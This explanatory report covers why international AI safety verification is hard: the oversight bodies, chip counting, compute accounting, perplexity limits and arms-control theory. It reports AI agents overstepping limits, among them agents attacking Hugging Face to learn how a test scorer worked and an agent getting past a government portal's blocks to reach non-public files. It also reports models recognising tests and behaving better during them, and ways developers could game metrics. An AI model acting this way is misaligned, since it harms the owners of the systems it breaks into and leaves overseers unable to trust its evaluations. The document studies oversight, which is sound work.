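# Why AI safety has been difficult to internationalise: verification, national security ties and the limits of consensus

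## What is AI safety verification, and which international bodies deal with it?

Governments have negotiated over the safety of advanced AI since 2023, when Britain hosted the first major summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. They now issue joint statements, share research and agree on some methods for testing models. However, no body with a worldwide remit can compel a company or state to allow inspection of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time) or the data centre that runs it. The European Union comes closest, because its AI Act binds companies that put models on the EU market, but the Act gives nobody the right to inspect a government programme in the United States or China.

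At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in late November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging member states to set up a framework for managing AI risks by 2027, with independent and credible oversight, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### What verification means

Oversight of that kind depends on verification, which means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is keeping a commitment. The parties can be two states, or a government and a company. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, lists things a developer might have to show, including how it trained a model, which safety tests it applied, what the tests found and how much computing power it has. The board adds that the checking must not expose the developer's proprietary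 information or weaken the system's security. This condition is hard to meet when the parties are rivals.

People often use "verification" loosely, for any kind of testing or disclosure. An example shows how verification differs from these. Suppose a group of states promise that their companies will test any model above a set capability before releasing it.

In an evaluation, a team gives a model a set of tasks, in biology or hacking for instance, and records how well it performs. The result applies only to the version tested. A foreign government that reads it still does not know whether the company released that same version, or whether it also released a stronger model without testing it.

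Another method is self-reporting, in which the company announces that it ran the tests and publishes a summary. Much of what outsiders know about AI safety comes from such reports, since developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, as UN India's *AI explained* notes. The reports may be accurate, but a rival state has no particular reason to believe them. The Scientific Advisory Board insists that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, but accepts it as a starting point because the more sophisticated technical checks would take years to build.

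To verify the promise, the verifier would need a list of every model that might exceed the threshold, complete enough that a hidden one would show up. It would also need a trustworthy record that tests took place before release, and some way to confirm that the model on sale is the one that was tested. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes this as turning governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, and adds that the mechanisms for checking them vary in maturity.

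What verification can show depends a good deal on how the claim is worded. "Set capability" needs a number and an agreed test to produce it. "Release" also needs a definition. In June 2026, a model that OpenAI was using internally got into an Australian government website, and a promise about released models would not have covered that model.

Enforcement is the response to an established breach, such as a fine or the loss of access to chips. It can fail separately from verification. States might detect every violation but lack the will to punish any of them, or they might agree on heavy penalties but rarely find violations to punish because they have no inspectors. Verification is also useful without punishment, because it lets a party that has kept its word prove it. The Scientific Advisory Board includes this confidence-building among the purposes of verification, alongside detecting and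 deterring violations.

### Five levels of commitment

International agreements on AI differ enormously in what they ask of the people who sign them. Five levels cover the range.

1. Shared statement. The parties endorse common language and change nothing they do. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in New Delhi in favour of secure, trustworthy and robust AI. It contained no concrete commitments, according to the AFP report in Daily Sabah (2026).
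2. Shared information. The parties tell one another about accidents, risks or research, and each decides what to pass on. The United States and China reached a narrow deal of this type, on AI incidents, in September 2026, as Joris de Mooij of New York University's Center on International Cooperation recounts in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).
3. Shared test methods. The parties agree on how to test a model well, without agreeing to let anyone test theirs. A network of government institutes finished its first guidance document on good evaluation practice in July 2026.
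4. Outside access. A developer lets somebody else examine its model. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreements with the UK's AI Security Institute and have given it frontier models to evaluate before deployment, Marta Granados Hernández writes for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis.
5. Binding limit with verification. The parties accept a restriction and accept inspection to prove they are observing it.

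For AI, the fifth level has only been proposed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban some lines of research. Verification is central to the draft because the two countries do not trust each other. Working examples come from other technologies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes case studies from nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls, including each arrangement's powers and instances of non-compliance.

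A government can move from the first level to the third without giving any outsider access to a model. At the fourth level, outsiders get access by invitation, which the host can withdraw. Refusing access counts as a breach only at the fifth level.

### The international bodies and the powers they lack

Safety institutes, whatever their official names, are government bodies that test advanced models. The British institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. The institute had no legal power over OpenAI, and CEPA points out that it cannot impose decisions on companies or governments.

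Ten of these institutes and offices belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now coordinated by the UK government. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has its own institute but is not on the list. In their founding mission statement, the members described themselves as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The Network can recommend ways of testing models, but it has no right of access to them.

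The UN General Assembly set up two newer bodies in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report, with shorter briefs as needed. The resolution requires the reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. It also cannot demand data from developers.

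The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society that lasts at most two days. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue produces a summary by the co-chairs and cannot adopt rules. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI, so neither can address the systems that worry rival states most.

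The AI summits are the best known of these gatherings and the least permanent. Host countries have organised them since Bletchley Park, and the main result is usually a declaration that governments may sign or ignore. After the New Delhi summit, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed the declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises", Dawn reported. The summits have no standing body to check whether signatories act on the declarations.

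### Why pressure rose in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, entered computer systems without authorisation. The largest case began on 8 July during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research institute that tests AI systems. METR judged that the attack served mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three organisations. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026)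 lists later reports of models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acting outside the bounds of safety tests, and a similar report from the UK institute's own testing.

In the Australian case, which did not involve a test, an OpenAI research team had an internal model look up public spending on medicines on 18 June. When a government portal for Medicare statistics blocked its requests, the agent found a way round the blocks and reached non-public files, Anthony Albanese said at the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). He said there was no evidence that any individual had suffered harm. Compton (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* that OpenAI's review found no sign of access to patient records, and that the company said it notified officials after discovering the activity. Albanese objected most to the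 notice, which was emailed to a public mailbox on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event.

Researchers disagree about what the incidents prove. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reply in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that a company failed to control its own systems and that the panel has turned an ordinary question of liability into a technical mystery.

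The two readings overlap, since the panel also says that basic cybersecurity practices were missing, but they call for different inspectors. Security audits and national courts could deal with much of the problem if it is mainly negligence. But if current training methods produce agents that conceal what they do, as the panel fears, someone has to examine the training, and no international body can request access to it.

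METR's investigation gives the best available picture of how outside access worked in practice. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand transcripts of agents at work. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, kept its planned remedies out of scope and could redact non-public information from the published report. METR says the company was forthcoming, expanded the data it provided when the investigators pointed out gaps, and made no important redactions that the report doesn't mention.

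METR stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledged in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this had influenced judgement calls in the drafting. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider future invitations. METR has since called for independent investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

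The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier, and that on 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council can make decisions that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them, and this meeting was only a briefing. That same week, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

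Some requests came from industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Council for common standards and fast incident reporting, which would reach the second and third levels. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). His proposal would need at least the fourth level, with access for states rather than for people the company invites.

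## What can an outside inspector check about an AI system?

Amodei's proposal that states should be able to assess frontier models assumes that they know which models exist and where they run. Most research on how to establish this begins with hardware. AI depends on chips, data and algorithms, and an inspector can physically count the chips. For that reason, *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, focuses mostly on ways to check what chips do.

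*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's work into checking that the computing a state declares is what the state says it is, and checking that the state hasn't left anything out, such as a hidden data centre or unlogged hours at a known one. Omissions are usually harder to catch, because the inspector has to become confident that something doesn't exist.

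### How big is a large training run?

Suppose a group of states agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) without telling the others. Laws in California and New York use the same figure to define a frontier model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

To turn that number into something an inspector could look for, assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. This is roughly what an Nvidia H100, a chip that came out in 2022, manages at 40% of its peak speed. Chips in large training runs rarely get near their peak, because they spend much of the time waiting for data. The sum then goes as follows:

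- 10²⁶ operations ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 30,000 chips ≈ 96 days

A chip-day is one chip working for one day. A developer could get 2.88 million chip-days by using 60,000 chips for 48 days, or six sites with 5,000 chips each for 96 days. At 700 watts per chip, 30,000 chips draw 21 megawatts before cooling, which is a lot of power but not unusual for a data centre.

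A country that owns a million of these chips has 365 million chip-days available each year, and the forbidden run would use about 0.8% of them. An inspector who could account for 99% of the country's AI computing would still not have ruled out the run. This is why researchers propose using several methods at once, and why small errors in each method matter.

### Finding and counting the chips

A registry is a list of every AI chip, with its owner and location. It supports claims about how many chips a state has and where, which are the starting point for any calculation like the one above. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest making the first count either at the factories or from owners' reports that inspectors then check. They think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies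 make advanced chips. Secret sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many buildings.

A chip registry requires no new technology but does need a complete first count, including chips that companies bought years before the agreement. Smuggling is its main weakness, since a chip that disappears between the factory and its first owner may never be registered.

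Inspectors can check the registry by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing security cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart say that governments could start doing this immediately if they agreed to let the inspectors in. Inspectors can confirm that the chips are present, but they can't see whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, because a rack looks the same either way. They also visit only the sites on their list.

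Chips could report their own location instead. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away but can't make the signal travel faster.

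This method would reveal only a chip's general location and would spare the owner a visit. But Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts the chip's key can let another device answer in the chip's place. They expect the method to need chips with better protection against tampering, or a second processor beside each existing chip.

### Checking what the chips did

Once the inspector knows where the chips are, the operator can hand over a log of the jobs the chips ran, showing how many chips each job used and for how long. Researchers call this compute accounting. The inspector has to check that the entries are true and that together they account for the chips' full capacity. If less than 2.9 million chip-days are unaccounted for, the chips could not have completed the forbidden run.

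Inspectors can use power meters to estimate a site's total computing from its electricity use. If a log accounts for only half of that electricity, it is incomplete. Baker and colleagues include such sensors among the methods that operators could retrofit to existing data centres, but they list several unsolved engineering problems, including how to predict the power that a given job should draw on a given set of chips. In the example above, an error of a few per cent in that prediction would be enough to hide a run.

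The meter would be even more useful if it could show what kind of work was being done. Training a model and serving customers produce different patterns of power use, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that an inspector could rely on the difference if a state tried to disguise it. Temporary access to the operator's code would help, since the inspector could record the pattern each kind of job produces on that particular machine.

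Network traffic gives a clearer signal. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model, while a chip generating text for a customer sends out little more than the text. An inspector could attach a device to the cables between chips to copy the data, then compare it with the log. Both sides would first have to examine the device, the inspector to check that it reports accurately and the inspected party to check that it doesn't leak data. Baker and colleagues think some versions of this would work with today's chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

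Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler variant, in which the inspector limits the traffic instead of reading it. They describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. The group could serve customers but couldn't usefully join a large training run. This approach requires physical access and monitoring but no access to code, and it needs only minor changes to existing technology. It would be less effective if developers found ways to train with much less communication, and many of them are working on this.

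The inspector can re-run part of the work to check that a particular log entry is true, which meters and network limits can't show. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The inspector picks some intervals at random and, for each, starts from the earlier copy, repeats the declared training on the declared data and checks that the result matches the later copy.

The sample can be fairly small. Suppose 1% of the intervals in the log are false and a re-run always exposes a false one. The chance of catching at least one in 300 random checks is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the log divides the run into 10,000 intervals, those checks repeat 3% of the work, which would occupy about 900 chips for 96 days. Shorter intervals would reduce the computation needed for the same number of checks.

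The inspector also needs somewhere to re-run the work. The operator will not send its model and data to a rival's computers, and the rival will not trust a result from the operator's. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". Identical programs can give slightly different results on different machines, so the inspector has to allow a margin. Baker and colleagues want better tests for code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. Re-running declared work also can't uncover a job that the operator left out of the log.

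The most precise method is attestation, in which the chip itself signs a record of what it ran. It builds on confidential computing, which uses hardware that runs a computation and certifies it while hiding the data and code from other parties. Attestation could support the claim that the model an evaluator tested is the same one the company later put on sale, which no other method on the list can establish directly.

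Some Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, but Scher and Thiergart warn that these chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The state being inspected owns the chips and can take them apart, and it may distrust the company that designed them, which is likely to be American. Baker and colleagues therefore list as an open problem how to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches a published design. They think attestation could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, though operators might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

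A compromise is to put a separate secure processor next to an ordinary chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the log. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

### Employees and intelligence agencies

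Inspectors may also learn about frontier training from the people who work on it. Whistleblower programmes invite staff to report violations confidentially, and in interviews an inspector can question engineers separately and compare their answers. Either method can help check almost any claim, including whether a secret site exists. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple and say that whistleblower programmes are ready to implement. They are much less sure how well either method would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

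In a simple model where 100 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. With ten people, it falls to 18%. If a government frightens its employees enough to cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, even a project known to 100 people has only about a 10% chance of exposure. Automation also lowers the chance of exposure, since AI agents that take over research work reduce the number of people who need to know.

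National intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without anyone's permission. They intercept communications, recruit sources and break into computers, and satellite images can reveal new buildings and power lines. Harack and colleagues think this kind of evidence gives a rough picture of a country's AI infrastructure but rarely shows what its computers are doing. The evidence is also hard to share, because a government that accuses a rival may have to reveal how it found out, and if it doesn't, other states have little reason to accept the accusation.

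Intelligence is probably most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. The host may refuse to let them in, but an agreement can define refusal itself as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of something worse.

### What the three studies conclude

All three studies conclude that states could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI computing, but they differ on how soon and on what states would have to accept.

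Scher and Thiergart are the most willing to rely on physical access. They say most of the methods they examined need years of research, but that inspectors inside data centres can often make up for missing technology. They therefore think verification is likely to be feasible even at short notice if governments want it badly enough. Their study assumes strong political will, so it isn't evidence that governments would accept the inspectors.

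Baker and colleagues put more weight on having several independent checks. Their six layers are security features in chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance alone, and a cheater would have to defeat all of them. For now, though, they expect a determined state could get round all the chip-based and sensor-based layers. The other three layers depend on people and need little preparation, but their value is uncertain.

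Harack and colleagues sound the most optimistic, concluding that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. The agreements they rate as verifiable today include pooling resources for a shared project and, within political limits, sharing chips or knowledge about risks. A limit on frontier training would require rules on what data centres may compute, which they rate as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. This would include installing special-purpose hardware in data centres and building a shared facility that both sides had checked. They see little prospect of verifying detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after five years.

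The studies also make different assumptions about the scale of what inspectors must check. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to split training among small data centres with almost no loss of efficiency, so their inspectors have to cover small sites as well. If they are right, monitoring only the largest facilities would miss a good deal of training.

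The agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it looks, since Aaron Scher worked on two of them and Miles Brundage on two. All three are also desk studies based on earlier literature and expert opinion. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Nobody knows how often a complete system would miss a real violation or raise a false alarm.

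### Why a fixed compute limit loses force

Even a perfect inspector can only enforce the limit that states have written down. Developers keep getting the same capability from less computing by improving their algorithms and data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls this an increase in software efficiency.

Suppose efficiency improves threefold after the states sign their agreement. A model that used to take 10²⁶ operations to train now takes about 3.3 × 10²⁵, so 10,000 chips can train it in the same 96 days. The run is well under the limit, so the developer doesn't have to report it. The inspector could count every chip and correctly find no violation, even though the model is as capable as the ones the agreement was meant to cover.

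This has already happened to the 10²⁶ figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer, including models that advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above that figure.

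States could lower the limit. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which 3,000 of the chips in the example could reach in 96 days. This threshold is near the bottom of the range Baker and colleagues consider, and each further reduction would cover more organisations and smaller sites.

Another option is to limit the total computing a developer uses rather than the size of each training run. Kaplan says computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use enormous amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and later stages of training. A cap on the total would be harder to evade. But it would also restrict a company's ordinary business, since the same chips serve its customers, and efficiency gains would eventually weaken this cap too.

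### Why safety is harder to check than compute

Chip-days can be added up across sites, and two inspectors who count them correctly will get the same total. Safety has no comparable unit, because a government may worry about biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, and a model that looks safe on one of these can look dangerous on another. Baker and colleagues treat the question of whether a model is safe as entirely separate from verification. They say an inspector may prove that a model stayed under a compute limit or scored below a threshold on a test, but someone still has to show that the limit or threshold is relevant to the danger.

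A model's behaviour also depends on its surroundings. The same weights can be harmless in a chat window and dangerous with access to a company's network. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised. An evaluator testing one agent at a time would not have seen this coordination.

Tests cover only a sample of what a model may face. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar cases. A popular model might handle a million such cases a day, so it could still fail almost a thousand times a day. The result also can't be extended to cases unlike the tests. Tests are even less reliable if the model can recognise them and behave better during them. Anthropic found more awareness of being tested in Claude Fable 5.2 than in three smaller models it trained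 at about the same time.

Software is also easy to copy. Training may occupy 30,000 chips for three months, but the result is a set of files, called weights, that somebody can move to another building in a few hours and run on far fewer chips. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards, after which the original test results no longer apply. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring a model in use requires knowing about every copy that is running. The most promising approach they found was to keep the weights in one data centre and watch it closely. That approach can't work for models that developers publish for anyone to download.

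Attestation would prove that the evaluator and the customer have the same model. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would still be unable to check many important properties, because the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity might provide a measure of capability, as chip-days do for hardware.

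A language model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on the token that actually follows is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that token. The average loss over a long text is called the log-perplexity, or simply the loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10.

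Developers usually measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Pachocki likes perplexity because it sums up broad ability in one number, keeps falling after scores on ordinary benchmarks have stopped rising, and can be a warning sign of abilities nobody has thought to test. He proposed that developers agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they had better ways to understand and monitor them.

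On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed using perplexity to set shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

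The limit may need to come soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.732. At the recent rate, going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about two and a half months.

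These figures mean little outside OpenAI because the company measures the loss on its own code. Its best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 0.761, while Anthropic gives 0.237 for Fable 5.2, but the difference doesn't show which model is better. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. This problem looks fixable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a third party could fairly easily assemble a common set of texts. The third party could then score models per character instead of per token.

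Anthropic's reply came on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. To begin with, it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several older OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives the numbers:

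| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture advances made after pretraining, and he wanted limits to draw on other measurements as well. Kaplan's figures therefore count against using perplexity alone, which Pachocki had not proposed.

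Kaplan's objection about gaming is more damaging for verification. A developer could change the last phase of pretraining, or train partly for some other goal, so that the loss looked worse while the finished model was just as good. The developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, since customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never uses the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and in some cases it may be unclear whether a change in training counts as gaming.

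Kaplan thinks capability tests on the finished model are harder to game, because a company that wanted a low score would have to make its product worse or lie. This is reasonable for a company with customers, but a government laboratory has none and could show the inspector a weakened copy while using the full model itself. The inspector would again have to prove that the model tested is the same as the one in use.

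Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in the rewards of even one can train a model to misbehave. The company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, with good reason, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to detect that it was being tested.

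His alternative is to track the loss along with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to employees', and test the strongest unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as a first standard that developers could improve, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think these auditors would need to read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal abilities the company had hidden. Companies guard this material closely. Pachocki wrote that even publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores "took some consideration", because they give competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

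## Why do states treat inspection as a security risk?

Inspection can expose companies' secrets to competitors, but governments also worry that a rival could use what its inspectors learn to gain an advantage in a war or an arms race. Political scientists have studied this problem for ordinary weapons, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Arms races are expensive, and both sides would often be better off keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons. States rarely agree to this, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this explanation incomplete, because a state that isn't cheating can prove it by letting its rival inspect it. They try to explain why states so often refuse inspection.

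States fear that inspectors will learn more than they came to find out. Someone who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn what other weapons are there and how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Inspection has to be thorough enough to deter cheating without giving the inspecting state a large military advantage.

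In their mathematical model, the need to deter cheating sets a minimum probability of detection, *t*min, and the need to protect the inspected state sets a maximum, *t*max. Above *t*max, the inspecting state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or arm than to keep the deal. A deal that relies on inspectors can exist only if *t*min ≤ *t*max. The minimum rises with the temptation to cheat, and the maximum falls when inspections expose more secrets.

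In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no maximum level of inspection and a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. So distrust alone doesn't prevent agreement in the model. The obstacle is that the inspecting state can't credibly promise not to exploit what it learns, which gives even an honest state a reason to keep inspectors out.

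States can sometimes avoid the security risk of inspections by monitoring each other from outside. If satellites and spies would detect cheating often enough, the parties can agree to a limit without admitting inspectors.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would gain 30 by cheating on an AI agreement and lose 60 in trade or access to chips if caught. If inspectors catch a fraction *p* of violations, the expected gain from cheating is 30 − 60*p*. This reaches zero at *p* = 0.5, so inspectors need to catch at least half of all violations to remove the incentive to cheat.

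Suppose this much inspection would expose secrets worth 25 to the inspected state, while the agreement itself is worth 20. Signing would leave the state 5 worse off, so it refuses, even if it never meant to cheat. If engineers can get the same detection rate while exposing secrets worth only 15, signing leaves the state 5 better off and the agreement holds.

Heavier penalties would also help. If the penalty were 120 instead of 60, inspectors would need to catch only a quarter of violations and could presumably see less. But if the penalty stayed at 60 and the gain from a violation rose to 45, they would need to catch three quarters.

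The example assumes that the cheater keeps its gain even after getting caught. Inspectors who stop a programme before it succeeds can take away that gain, so their speed matters as well as their odds of detecting the cheating. A battleship took years to build, whereas a large AI training run takes a few months and leaves the developer with a model that it can copy.

### Evidence from earlier arms control

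Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods, and Iraq is the starkest case. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors tried to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself from a coup. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons work also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors couldn't investigate the weapons work without learning about his security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

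The great powers of the 1920s and 1930s managed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Shipyards built warships slowly and in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory making civilian planes could soon switch to bombers, and governments would have needed inspectors to check which it was making. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks had run dangerously low. The head of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop relying on British protection if it found out.

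Cold War negotiators found a way to limit what inspections revealed. During talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. American officials later realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. In the second round of talks, they proposed access to one production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The treaty that followed eliminated the whole class of land-based intermediate-range missiles.

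These histories support the theory, though they leave room for other causes. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but we can't tell from that figure how much of the spending better inspection methods could have prevented. Soviet politics also contributed to the missile treaty. By Coe and Vaynman's account, Soviet leaders accepted inspections largely because they decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would do little harm to Soviet power. Vaynman has since written a book on how leadership changes and unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

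### What an AI inspection could give away

The trade-off is worst when the thing to be checked is hard to tell apart from something harmless and sits close to other secrets. AI has both problems, since the same chips can serve customers, train a new model or run military applications. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how overlap between civilian and military uses affects arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their work to AI and concludes that the more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection is likely to reveal.

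The most direct risk is the theft of a model's weights, since an inspector could copy them during a visit, which isn't possible with a missile. A rival state could then run the copy or search it for weaknesses that also affect the original.

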